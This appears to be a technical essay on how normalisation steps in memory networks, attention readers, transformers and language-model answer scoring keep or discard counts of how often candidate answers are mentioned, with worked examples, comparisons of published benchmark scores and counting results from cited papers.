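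Memories of fixed length are still in use. In *Lattice*, Karami and Mirrokni (2025) describe a language model that rescales each memory slot to length 1 after every update, an effect they compare to a forgetting gate. The model adds only the part of the new information that is perpendicular to the slot. Information that points the same way as the slot therefore leaves it unchanged, and repetition leaves even less of a trace than in EntNet. At 110 million parameters, Lattice still predicted both web text and books better than all six designs it was compared with. Discarding the length seems to hurt mainly on tasks where the number of mentions helps to find the answer.

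### How much of the count can survive in a direction

The example with A and B ignores the keys, so it exaggerates how much information about frequency is lost. A slot starts out as its key, and each mention turns it further towards the candidate's windows. The angle it has turned through therefore gives some indication of the number of mentions.

Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, use the same idea on purpose. Their memory for agents that learn by trial and error adds up one vector for each step of experience and divides the sum by its length. They point out that with this division alone, an agent couldn't tell one occurrence of an experience from two, so they first add an offset, a vector that doesn't depend on the agent's experience. In their proof, the offset is an extra number that always equals 1. For example, the sum (3, 4) becomes (3, 4, 1), and dividing by the length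 gives (0.588, 0.784, 0.196). Dividing the first two numbers by the third recovers the original 3 and 4.

EntNet's key acts as a similar but weaker offset. If the windows are identical unit vectors perpendicular to the key, each mention halves the angle between the slot and the windows, from 90 degrees to 45, then 22.5 and so on. The table shows the resulting scores for a candidate whose windows match the query by 0.3 and whose key doesn't match it at all.

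| Mentions | Score without division | Score with division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.30 |

One mention is still distinguishable from two, but three and five are almost the same. In principle the exact angle still determines the count. Hwang and colleagues' agents could work it out in a later layer, but the CBT network has no such layer and only takes the dot product of each slot with the query. Training might partly solve this if all the keys had something in common and the query pointed away from it, because a slot's score would then rise as its key faded.

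Differences between the windows can also preserve part of the count. Suppose a character's windows share a component, for example because the character is usually the one acting. Suppose also that each window's match with this shared direction is 0.5, and that the remaining parts of the windows are perpendicular to one another. As the network adds the windows, the shared part accumulates faster than the rest. Even with division after every window, the slot's match with the shared direction rises from 0.50 after one mention to 0.74 after five. If the query also points in that direction, a character mentioned five times still has an advantage over one mentioned once, though far less than a factor of five.

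A network can also learn to store a number as the direction of a vector. EntNet made no errors on the bAbI counting task, which has questions such as how many objects a person is carrying, but it had trainable matrices and received the right number as feedback during training. The simplified network has no such matrices, so a repeated mention can only make a vector longer, and the division then removes most of the count.

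### The scores on names and common nouns

Henaff and colleagues compared both versions of EntNet with other single-pass models, which have to read the story before they see the query. All scores except EntNet's come from Hill and colleagues. LSTMs are a type of recurrent neural network.

| Single-pass model | Named entities | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram model with cache | 0.439 | 0.577 |
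| LSTM, context and query | 0.418 | 0.560 |
| LSTM with attention to windows of the context | 0.436 | 0.582 |
| EntNet, general | 0.484 | 0.540 |
| EntNet, simplified | 0.616 | 0.588 |

The simplified network beats the general one by 13.2 points on names and 4.8 points on common nouns. It has the best score in both columns, but chance could easily explain its 0.6-point lead over the LSTM with attention on common nouns, given about 2,500 questions. It also beats the plain window-based memory network, which can use the query to search the story and scored 0.493 on names and 0.554 on common nouns. The best attention-based readers of 2016 scored much higher, up to 0.732 on names and 0.714 on common nouns.

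The comparison somewhat favours EntNet. Its keys and windows depend on the candidate set, so it has the ten possible answers before it starts reading, though not the query. An ordinary LSTM reads the story without the candidate list.

The larger gain on names fits the frequency explanation, because counts within the passage are a better guide to names than to common nouns. But the simplified network is far more accurate than counting alone, which scores 0.335 on names, so it must also use the words around the gap and around each mention.

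Henaff and colleagues took the result as a sign that the network can build an internal representation of the story. This is harder to accept because the simplified version, which did best on real books, lacks most of the mechanisms for tracking a changing world. With U set to zero, the proposed change no longer depends on what the slot already contains, and without the division, the slot's old content does not fade. The network can add another window to Cropper's slot, but it has no reliable way to replace an old fact about him with a new one.

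### Several changes, and no score for the one that matters

Henaff and colleagues write that removing the division helps because the maximum-frequency baseline does much better than chance, and the normalisation step "hides this useful frequency-based information". The algebra shows that the step can hide this information, but not how much of the 13.2 points comes from that effect.

The two versions of EntNet in the table differ in U, V, W, the function φ and the normalisation step. Henaff and colleagues write that they found normalisation to hurt performance, which suggests that they ran the simplified network both with and without it. But they published no score for the simplified network with normalisation, which is needed to isolate the effect of that step.

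That missing score would also help explain the general network's result on names. In principle, the general network could have learned to behave exactly like the simplified one with division, by setting U and V to zero and W to the identity. (The function φ starts training as the identity.) If the simplified network with division scores about 0.484 on names, the loss of frequency information could account for nearly the whole gap. If it scores close to 0.616, the general network did worse mostly because its extra matrices were hard to train or fitted the training books too closely. Such overfitting is likely with names because each book has its own characters.

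Even if removing the division helped a lot, restoring the count might not be the reason. The division also makes the network forget early windows, so removing it may help because the decisive mention is often early. Dividing once at the end, instead of after every window, would remove the count without favouring recent windows, but Henaff and colleagues don't mention trying this.

The division also limits how much probability the network can give any candidate. If the query and the slots all have length 1, every score lies between −1 and 1. Even if the right candidate scores 1 and the other nine score −1, softmax gives the right one a probability of only 45%. Training can raise this limit by making the query vector longer, but that may take a while, particularly at the low fixed learning rate that Henaff and colleagues used on the CBT. Removing the division lets the slots grow to any length,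 which lifts the limit and would improve the network's results even without any help from frequency.

Frequency is still the most natural explanation. The signal is strong in the data, the division demonstrably weakens it, and the gain is larger where the signal is more useful. But this explanation is after the fact, and Henaff and colleagues do not report checking whether the simplified network favours frequent candidates more than the general one does.

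### Replications and later versions

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the CBT result or a test of EntNet on the CBT with and without the division. The follow-up work used other tasks and mostly kept the division.

Mofakhami and Yavari, in *Reproduction of "Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks"*, rebuilt the network and ran it on the first seven bAbI tasks. Their error was 0% on the simplest task, as in the original, but 79.6% instead of 9.6% on the task that requires combining three facts. On a task that depends on word order, their error was 0.3%, which they compared with an original figure of 33.8%. That comparison is misleading, because the original figure comes from a version that ignores word order, and Henaff and colleagues' main version made no errors on this task. Henaff and colleagues also trained each bAbI network ten times and kept the best run,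 because the results varied so much. They give no such details for the CBT, so we don't know how much the two EntNet scores would vary from run to run.

Liu, Cohn and Baldwin (2018), in *Recurrent Entity Networks with Delayed Memory Update for Targeted Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, adapted the network to detect opinions about places, such as whether a neighbourhood is safe or expensive. They kept the normalisation step and gave the same reason for it, that it lets the network forget outdated information. In their experiments they varied the number of slots but not the normalisation. Their task would also be a poor test of the frequency explanation, because the number of times a place occurs has little to do with the answer. The network reads a single sentence about one or two places and chooses between positive, negative and no opinion.

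Aina, Silberer and colleagues (2019), in *What do Entity-Centric Models Learn?*, used the network to work out which character a word like "you" or "she" refers to in scripts of the television series *Friends*. Here the candidates are the characters, so frequency could matter. They also kept the division, and they replaced the dot product with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ignores length. Removing the division from their version would only change how far each new word turns the slot. It would not bring the count back into the scores, because a slot five times as long has the same cosine.

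The adapted network did much better than an ordinary LSTM on the less common characters. Aina and colleagues attribute this largely to the fact that the network uses the same vector for a character whether the character is speaking or being referred to, which makes it easy to learn that "I" means whoever is speaking. The network failed their tests of whether it had stored facts about the characters, such as their gender, and they concluded that it does not really build representations of entities.

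## Which other models keep candidate counts, and which lose them?

A model that scores candidates by their mentions must combine several mentions into one score, and how it combines them determines whether frequency can help. The Recurrent Entity Network adds up windows of text. Most other reading models from 2015 and 2016 used attention, which gives every word of the passage a weight, and the weights sum to one.

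Suppose a passage mentions candidate A five times and candidate B once. Each mention of A gets an attention weight of 0.1, the mention of B gets 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 goes to other words.

| Rule | A (five mentions) | B (one mention) | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Mean of the weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | B |
| Maximum of the weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | B |

B's mention fits the query better than any single mention of A, so A can only win if the number of mentions matters.

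*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves a general version of this for networks that combine vectors from a point's neighbours in a graph. If each kind of item has a suitable vector and the number of items is limited, the sum of the vectors shows which items occurred and how often. The mean shows only their proportions, so it can't distinguish A, B from A, A, B, B. The maximum shows only which items occurred, so it can't even distinguish A, B from A, A, A, B.

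Summing the weights of a candidate's mentions lets the count influence the score but doesn't record it, since a sum of 0.5 can come from five mentions at 0.1 or one at 0.5. The maximum can still depend on frequency when the weights vary, because a frequent candidate has more chances of one good match. If each mention's score were a random number between 0 and 1, the maximum would average 0.83 for five mentions and 0.5 for one. The mean would average 0.5 in both cases.

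### The Attention Sum Reader

Kadlec and colleagues built the Attention Sum Reader around the sum. One recurrent network reads the passage forwards and backwards and produces a vector **f**_i for each word *i*, which reflects the word's surroundings. Another turns the query into a vector **g**. Softmax then converts the dot products **f**_i · **g** into attention weights s_i, and the probability that candidate *w* is the answer is proportional to

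Σ s_i, summed over all positions *i* where *w* occurs.

Kadlec and colleagues call this pointer sum attention. After this sum, the model only compares the candidates, so the count directly affects the answer. Bajgar and colleagues trained the same reader on more data, a set of 14 million questions.

If all mentions of a candidate match the query equally well, *n* mentions give it *n* times the weight of one. Because the weights are exponentials, this has the same effect as adding ln *n* to the dot product of a single mention. A's five mentions add 1.61, so B's single mention would need a dot product at least 1.61 higher than A's to win. In the example, it is only ln 3, or 1.10, higher, so B loses.

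Attention weights are always positive, so if the other dot products stay the same, another mention can only improve a candidate's position relative to the others. In the simplified Recurrent Entity Network, by contrast, a badly matching mention can lower its candidate's score.

If all the dot products were equal, pointer sum attention would match the maximum-frequency baseline, because each candidate's score would be its share of the document's words. An untrained Attention Sum Reader is probably close to this, since Kadlec and colleagues started the word vectors at small random values. Training then adds information from the query to the scores.

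A statistical argument also supports the sum. If the answer is a random mention from the passage, each candidate's probability before we look at the query is proportional to its count. Bayes' rule then multiplies the count by how well the query fits the candidate. The summed attention has the same form, since it equals the number of mentions times their average weight. So the reader has a built-in bias towards frequent candidates, which suits the CBT and the news questions. On a test like WikiHop, where the most frequent candidate is no better than a random one, training would have to overcome this bias.

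Kadlec and colleagues write that the summation "inherently favours frequently occurring tokens", so they checked how accuracy varied with the right answer's frequency rank among the candidates. Accuracy was highest when the answer was the most frequent candidate and dropped significantly as its rank fell. The pattern was similar on the news questions and the CBT.

Summing may not be the cause of the drop. A rarely mentioned person also comes with less text that could identify them, which would make the question harder for any reader. A reader that makes the best possible use of frequency will also do worse on rare answers, because it correctly treats them as less likely. To separate these causes, we would need the same curve for a reader that takes the maximum, which Kadlec and colleagues don't give.

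One of their failures shows how the causes can combine. The right answer, entity43, occurred three times in the article, once together with the word "film". Another candidate, entity11, occurred seven times, six of them with "film". Kadlec and colleagues suspect that this word misled the model. If attention depended only on "film", the sum would favour entity11 by six to one. The mean would also favour it, with six mentions out of seven against one out of three, and only the maximum would score the two equally.

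Other reader models also adopted pointer sum attention. In *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension*, Dhingra, Liu and colleagues (2016) describe a network that reads the passage several times, each time multiplying each word's vector by a summary of the query made for that word. The network applies pointer sum attention as its last step, and they too note that this favours frequent entities.

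### Blending the mentions into one vector

The Attentive Reader, which Hermann and colleagues introduced with the news questions, computes attention in a similar way but uses it differently. It multiplies each word's vector by its weight and adds up the results:

**r** = s₁**f**₁ + s₂**f**₂ + … 

It then combines **r** with the query to form a vector **m**, and scores each candidate by the dot product of **m** and the candidate's word vector.

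A frequent candidate contributes more often to **r**, so the blend contains information about frequency. In the example, if each mention of A has the vector (1, 0), the mention of B has the vector (0, 1), and we ignore the other words, the blend is (0.5, 0.3). If the network compares it directly with the two candidates, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.3, the same as with the sum.

A problem arises when a third candidate, C, has a vector (0.71, 0.71) that lies between the other two. C scores 0.57 and wins, although it received no attention. In an example from Kadlec and colleagues, a passage reports that people saw a UFO in January and again in March, and the query is about when an observer spotted one. January and March should receive equal attention, but the word closest to the average of their vectors may well be February, as they confirmed for Word2Vec, a widely used set of word vectors. Pointer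 sum attention can only choose a word that received attention, so it would answer January or March.

The Attention Sum Reader scored 69.5% on CNN and 73.9% on the Daily Mail, against 63.0% and 69.0% for the Attentive Reader. Two other models scored higher than the Attention Sum Reader on CNN, so its lead over the Attentive Reader can't be attributed to the sum alone. A simplified blending reader by Chen, Bolton and Manning scored 72.4%. The Dynamic Entity Representation network, which keeps a vector for each entity and takes the element-wise maximum over its mentions, scored 70.7% in its basic version and 72.9% in its best.

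These comparisons are loose because several of the rival readers used dropout, a training method that reduces overfitting, and some started from word vectors trained on other text. Kadlec and colleagues also found that results from identical settings varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.5 points. Still, the scores show that a reader can do well on CNN without adding up attention over mentions. Taking the maximum preserves some information about frequency when mentions differ, and a network that reads the whole article may detect importance in other ways, such as from who appears in the first sentence.

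### The summed score against the single best window

Hill and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the last step of their best window-based memory network. In training, the network picks the single window of the right answer that best matches the query, and learns to score it above the windows of all other candidates. To answer a test question, it applies softmax to all the windows' scores and adds up the weights for each candidate.

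This network scored 66.8% on CNN. When Hill and colleagues used only the single best window to choose the answer, accuracy fell to 62.0%, which means about 150 fewer correct answers on a test set of about 3,200 questions. They made the same change to three other versions of the network, including a combination of several networks, and accuracy fell by three to five points each time on both validation and test questions.

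This result is more informative than the comparison between different readers because summing improved the score even though training focused on single windows. But the gain may not come from frequency alone. Summing also lets the network combine several pieces of evidence, so one misleading window does less damage. The mean would have helped separate the two effects, since it uses all the windows but ignores how many there are. Hill and colleagues don't report a score for the mean, and they ran this experiment only on CNN, not on the CBT.

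### What softmax loses and what it keeps

The Attention Sum Reader still benefits from frequency even though it uses softmax, which is itself a normalisation, because softmax removes absolute counts but keeps their ratios.

Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2018), in *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering*, use pictures of cats to explain how attention loses the count. One picture shows a single cat, and another shows two copies of the same cat side by side. A network detects the cats, gives each the same vector **c**, and adds the vectors using softmax weights. The single cat gets a weight of 1. The two cats get 0.5 each, and 0.5**c** + 0.5**c** is **c** again. Both pictures therefore produce the same vector, so the network can't use it to count the cats. Repeating the attention step doesn't help, because identical cats get identical weights every time.

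One remedy is to drop the normalisation, as Henaff and colleagues did in the Recurrent Entity Network, but Zhang and colleagues argue against this for their task. With ten cats, all the numbers in the vector would be ten times as large as with one, and later layers would have to learn that this means "ten". Networks are also sensitive to the scale of their inputs. They cite an earlier experiment in which removing the requirement that weights sum to one didn't improve counting.

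After the sum, the Recurrent Entity Network only has to pick the highest score, whereas a network that answers "How many cats?" has to output a number. Zhang and colleagues compute this number from the attention weights before normalisation, correcting for overlapping detections of the same animal. When the detections don't overlap and the weights are all 0 or 1, their method adds up the weights.

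The same loss affects transformers, the networks behind modern language models. In each of its many layers, a transformer updates the vector of each word, or token, by adding a softmax-weighted average over the other tokens. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove that a transformer can't count if it has no information about positions and every token can attend to every other one. Their example is the sequences "10" and "1100", which contain 1s and 0s in the same proportions.

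Say that a token gives each 0 a dot product of *a* and each 1 a dot product of *b*, and that there are *n*₀ zeros and *n*₁ ones. The total attention on the ones is

*n*₁e^b / (*n*₀e^a + *n*₁e^b) = e^b / ((*n*₀/*n*₁)e^a + e^b)

The right-hand side contains the counts only as the ratio *n*₀/*n*₁, which is 1 for both sequences. The new vector for 0 is therefore the same in both sequences, and so is the new vector for 1. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so the two sequences remain indistinguishable however many layers follow.

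Real language models have position information, and most let a token attend only to earlier ones, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Barbero and colleagues argue that exact counting is still hard for them. When they asked Gemini 1.5, a Google model, to count items in long sequences, its errors grew quickly with length and its most common answer was 100. They also prove that, if position information fades with distance, each extra copy of the last token in a long sequence changes the final vector less, until the difference is too small for the computer's number format to represent. In Gemma 7B, a smaller Google model, this happened at around 50 repetitions of a digit, which is far more than the number of times a CBT passage mentions any character.

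### One divisor for all candidates, or one for each

A model only needs relative counts to pick the most frequent candidate. In "1100", the ones and zeros tie, as they do in "10". In "110", with equal dot products, the ones get two thirds of the attention, which is enough to identify them as the more frequent candidate.

The general rule is simple. Let candidate *i* have *n*_i mentions with an average weight of *m*_i before normalisation. Softmax over the whole passage gives it a score of

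*n*_i *m*_i / *Z*

where *Z* is the total over all words. Every candidate has the same divisor, so the order of the candidates doesn't change. If each candidate has its own divisor *Z*_i instead, the order can change, and if *Z*_i grows in proportion to *n*_i, the count cancels completely.

A reader could, for example, apply softmax to each candidate's mentions separately. A's five mentions would then get a weight of 0.2 each and B's single mention a weight of 1. Each candidate's weights add up to 1, so any difference in their scores must come from how well the mentions match, not how many there are.

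The Recurrent Entity Network divides each memory slot by that slot's own length, which can hide the frequency signal. Its final softmax over the ten slots does not change their ranking, because it divides every slot's value by the same total. Whether a normalisation hides the signal therefore depends less on its formula than on whether it scales the slots separately or together.

### Recovering the count with a reference token

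Softmax attention can preserve even absolute counts if the sequence contains a token whose count is known. If we put a special token at the start of both "10" and "1100", and all tokens get equal attention, the special token's share is 1/3 in the first sequence and 1/5 in the second, so attention no longer gives the same result for both. The constant offset in Hwang and colleagues' memory for agents similarly preserves the count when the sum is divided by its length.

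Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, prove that this is enough for a task in which the model must label each letter in a sequence with the number of times it occurs. Their transformer has a single layer, with one attention step followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. With the special token, it can solve the task perfectly using one hidden neuron in the feed-forward network. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and vectors with at least as many entries as the alphabet has letters, so that the letters' vectors can all be perpendicular to each other.

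They also trained such models on sequences of ten letters from an alphabet of 32. Without the special token, softmax models came close to 100% accuracy only when both the vectors and the hidden layer had more than 32 numbers, because these models have to keep an inventory, with a hidden neuron for every letter. The inventory works partly because all sequences had the same length, so a letter's proportion determines its count. With the special token, a model with two hidden neurons reached 99.9%.

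Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that transformers can decide any property that combines polynomial inequalities between counts, such as whether one word occurs more often than another or whether the product of two counts exceeds a third. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, find that vocabulary size can limit a transformer's ability to count. In one task, the model must give the count of the most frequent token in a sequence. A one-layer transformer can do this if its vectors have as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, but not if they have far fewer, because each token can no longer have its own direction.

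The proof uses sequences in two halves, with no token occurring twice in the same half. The highest count is 2 if the halves share a token and 1 if they don't. To tell which, the model has to pass a full list of the first half's tokens through its attention step. The capacity of that step is the vector size times the number of attention heads (parallel attention steps) times the bits per number. This product therefore has to grow with the vocabulary or the sequence length, whichever is smaller. The theory leaves out normalisation layers, and the capacity argument doesn't extend to deeper transformers. For those, Yehudai and colleagues prove that the network must become more and more sensitive to small differences between vectors, which makes the solution hard to learn.

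This limit matters less for a test with a candidate set. A model that can identify the ten candidates in a CBT question has only ten counts to keep apart, and even the small readers of 2015 used vectors with at least a hundred numbers. Pointer sum attention adds up weights by position, outside any vector, so it avoids the problem of counts sharing the same space.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers also use layer normalisation, which resembles the Recurrent Entity Network's division. It subtracts the average of a vector's numbers from each of them and rescales the result to a fixed length. Most models then multiply each number by its own learned gain and add a learned offset.

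Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023), in *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, tested the effect of normalisation on a task with coloured grids. For each cell, the model had to output how many cells shared its colour. They trained one-layer transformers on grids of up to 6×6 cells and also tested them on larger ones.

| Model | 6×6 | 10×10 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (softmax and layer normalisation) | 32.5% | 25.4% | 30.8% |
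| Neither | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No softmax, layer normalisation after attention | 99.97% | 80.9% | 33.8% |
| No softmax, layer normalisation in the feed-forward part | 97.5% | 40.5% | 34.1% |

Without either normalisation, the model learned to give every cell of the same colour a fixed weight and add up the weights. With layer normalisation alone, it could still count cells in grids of the size it had trained on but failed on much larger ones. Ouellette and colleagues believe that the learned gain can turn normalised values back into counts, but only for the range of counts in the training data.

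The standard model's failure is harder to interpret because the experiment doesn't isolate the harm from softmax. The model also had a different feed-forward part, with two large layers instead of a single linear one, and the table has no model with softmax but without layer normalisation.

In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) derived how long the longest learned vector must be in each arrangement for their model to count correctly. The model has to count the spaces in a text of up to *L* characters, treating all letters as the same symbol. It has one attention layer with one head and no feed-forward part, and uses a boundary token at the end as the reference. The matrices that transform vectors before attention are fixed, and the model has no position information. Its output is a single number, rounded to the nearest integer.

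| Attention | Layer normalisation | Cost of counting to *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (no softmax) | None | Constant |
| Softmax | After attention, with gain | Grows as *L*^(3/4) |
| Softmax | None | Grows as *L* |
| Softmax | Before attention, with gain | Grows as *L* |
| Softmax | After attention, no gain | Grows as *L*^(3/2) |
| Softmax | Before attention, no gain | Impossible beyond a certain *L* |

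Increasing the length from 100 to 1,000 characters multiplies the resources needed by about 6, 10 or 32, depending on the arrangement. Linear attention uses the dot products directly as weights. Each space adds the same vector to the sum, so the sum gives the exact number of spaces at any length.

In a text of *n* spaces, softmax gives the spaces *n*/(*n* + γ) of the attention, where γ is the weight of the boundary token relative to one space. If γ is 1, their share rises from 0.50 for one space to 0.67 for two, but only from 0.900 for nine to 0.909 for ten. A linear output needs equal steps. The model can make the steps nearly equal by giving the boundary token a very large weight, but then they are all tiny, and it needs long vectors to magnify them.

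Layer normalisation after attention turns the count into an angle, as happens in the memory slots of the Recurrent Entity Network. If the model has a learned gain, it needs shorter vectors than a model without layer normalisation to count equally far, because the steps along an arc stay nearly equal for longer. When Shaffy and colleagues trained such models, the countable length grew with the permitted vector length as the theory predicted, both for softmax without layer normalisation and for layer normalisation after attention without gain. Models with the gain counted much further, but the results did not clearly show the predicted growth rate.

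How often a model normalises its slots also affects how well it keeps counts. The general Recurrent Entity Network normalises after every window, so after five identical windows perpendicular to the key, the angle between the slot and the windows is under 3 degrees. If it normalised only once, at the end, the angle would be 11 degrees, which would make five mentions easier to tell from six.

Shaffy and colleagues found that the cost stays bounded in all the softmax arrangements if the model chooses between separate labels for "0", "1", "2" and so on instead of producing a number. Choosing a label only requires the counts to stay in the right order, and normalisation brings them closer together without changing their order. However, the winning label's lead shrinks as the input gets longer. In a trained model, it fell from about 0.001 at 100 characters to a millionth at 1,000.

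The count is less reliable for choosing a candidate, because the choice also depends on how well each mention matches the query. In the Recurrent Entity Network with division, for example, a candidate with five mentions that each match by 0.30 loses to one with three mentions that each match by 0.31.

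## What is lost when a language model's answer scores are normalised?

A language model can answer a question with candidate answers even if it never learned to choose from a list. The evaluator picks the candidate to which the model gives the highest probability, as with GPT-2 on the CBT. Because these raw scores depend partly on how common each answer is in ordinary text, many researchers adjust them afterwards. This normalisation can remove useful frequency information, much as the Recurrent Entity Network lost it by dividing each memory slot by its length.

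### Why long and rare answers start at a disadvantage

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of an answer *y* after a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

A language model scores an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. None of these exceeds one, so each extra token tends to lower the score. An answer of four tokens with probability 0.5 each scores 0.0625, which is lower than a single-token answer with probability 0.1.

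A rarely worded answer can also score low because the model gives much of its probability to other wordings of the same idea. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), named after this problem, gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The candidates are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a language model spreads its probability over all possible texts, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. "Puddle" can then beat "whirlpool bath" even if the model gives baths in general far more probability than puddles. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-3 correctly prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but prefers "Canada" when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A."

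### Dividing by length

The simplest correction takes the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum, and divides by the number of tokens:

score(*y*) = ln P(*y* | *x*) / (number of tokens in *y*)

The four-token answer now scores ln 0.5 = −0.69 and the single-token answer scores ln 0.1 = −2.30, so the longer answer ranks higher. Some evaluators divide by the number of characters instead of tokens.

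Dividing an answer's score by its length in tokens also removes part of the effect of corpus frequency. Tokenisers usually keep common words whole and break rare ones into pieces, so rare words tend to have more tokens. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is one reason dividing by length works.

Length normalisation can also overcorrect, because the later tokens of a rare name are easy to predict from the first. If a name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.95 and 0.95, its total probability is 0.009, but its average log-probability is −1.57, the same as for a single token with a probability of 0.21. It would therefore outscore a one-token name with a probability of 0.05, even though the one-token name is more than five times as likely.

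### Dividing by the answer's prior probability

Another correction compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral prompt *u*, such as "Answer:". The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI = ln P(*y* | *x*) − ln P(*y* | *u*)

In this invented example, the question makes both words more likely:

| | Common word | Rare word |
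|---|---|---|
| Probability after the neutral prompt | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Probability after the question | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Ratio | 5 | 40 |

Raw probability picks the common word and PMI picks the rare one. Which is right depends on how the test's designers chose the answers. By Bayes' rule, P(*y* | *x*) is proportional to P(*x* | *y*) × P(*y*), so dividing by the prior P(*y*) leaves only how well the question fits the answer. The best score multiplies this fit by the probability *t*(*y*) that the test has *y* as its answer:

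best score = *t*(*y*) × P(*y* | *x*) / P(*y*)

If the designers remove random words from ordinary text, the common word is the answer 100 times as often as the rare one. The prior then cancels out, raw probability is the right score, and the common word is correct with a probability of 93%. If they are equally likely to choose either word, the ratio is the right score, and the rare word is correct with a probability of 89%. Between these extremes, the common word is the better pick only if it is the answer more than eight times as often as the rare one. (All this assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate.)

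### Calibration on an input without content

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, developed a similar correction mainly for tests in which every question has the same possible answers, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews. Their prompts often contain a few solved examples, followed by the new review. To measure the model's bias, they replace the review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and record the resulting answer probabilities **p**_cf. They then adjust the probabilities **p** for the real review:

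**q** = softmax(W**p** + **b**), where W = diag(**p**_cf)⁻¹ and **b** = 0

The matrix W divides each answer's probability by the probability the model gives that answer for an input without content, such as "N/A", as *RBCorr* (2026) also notes. Applying softmax afterwards doesn't change the order of the answers. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A". If it gives "Positive" 55% for a review, the review is classified as negative after the division, because 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 is less than 0.45/0.382 = 1.18. The method needs a known set of answers, so it suits tests with candidate answers but not free text. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) finds this limitation in calibration methods generally.

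Zhao and colleagues found that corpus frequency clearly affected GPT-3's answers on DBPedia, a test that asks for the topic of a text. GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and the frequency of a topic's name on the web had a correlation of 0.67 with how often the model chose it. This preference is no help, because the test uses its 14 topics equally often. Calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 22.0% to 59.7% when the prompt contained no solved examples, but only from 82.3% to 86.9% with eight. On LAMA, which asks for facts such as where someone was born, calibration raised accuracy from 23.5% to 30.1% without examples and made almost no difference with four (62.0% before, 61.8% after).

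An input without content can still favour one label. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model must judge whether a sentence answers a question. If "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, they match, so the model leans towards "entailment", the label for a sentence that contains the answer. Dividing the answer scores by the label probabilities from this input introduces a new bias.

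### Corpus frequency or context frequency

The reference prompt determines what a correction removes. A neutral prompt such as "Answer:" measures only how likely an answer is in general, so dividing by that likelihood removes the effect of corpus frequency. A name that occurs often in the passage keeps its advantage, because language models tend to repeat words from the prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured this tendency on LAMA with four solved examples in the prompt. A GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters repeated one of the four example answers in 50.2% of cases, while the correct rate of repetition was 24.7%.

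If the reference prompt contains the passage but not the question, dividing by a candidate's probability given that prompt also removes the effect of how often the candidate appears in the passage. The probabilities below are invented for the story about Esther, which mentions Cropper four times and Baxter, the right answer, once.

| | Cropper | Baxter |
|---|---|---|
| After a neutral prompt | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
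| After the passage alone | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| After the passage and the query | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Ratio to the neutral prompt | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Ratio to the passage alone | 7.5 | 20 |

Only the last ratio picks Baxter. But the most frequent candidate is the right answer to about a third of the CBT's named-entity questions, so a correction that cancels that candidate's advantage would probably lose more correct answers than it gains.

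Holtzman and colleagues use short references, such as "because" or "the answer is:", that leave out the passage. Zhao and colleagues keep the solved examples in the reference, so they also remove the advantage of a label that happens to be common among those examples. This makes sense because a few random examples are little help in predicting the next review's label. On LAMA, they use a reference such as "N/A was born in", which removes the advantage of common birthplaces. On WikiHop and MedHop, the two tests built from databases, a similar reference would remove a useful signal, because the most common answer to each type of question is often right.

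*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) builds its reference from random words in the test's own texts. This reflects the vocabulary of the whole test, but not the word counts in any one passage. Shuffling the words of a single passage would keep its word counts but destroy most of its meaning, so the shuffled passage could serve as a reference for context frequency alone.

### Where PMI helps and where it hurts

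Holtzman and colleagues compared these scores on 16 sets of questions, giving the models no solved examples. The table shows some of their results for the largest GPT-3. The "prior alone" column gives the accuracy of always choosing the answer that is most likely after the neutral prompt. This is a maximum-frequency baseline that uses the model's probabilities instead of corpus counts.

| Test | Chance | Prior alone | Raw probability | Average per token | PMI |
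|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| StoryCloze | 50% | 51.9% | 79.3% | 83.1% | 84.0% |
| COPA | 50% | 56.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

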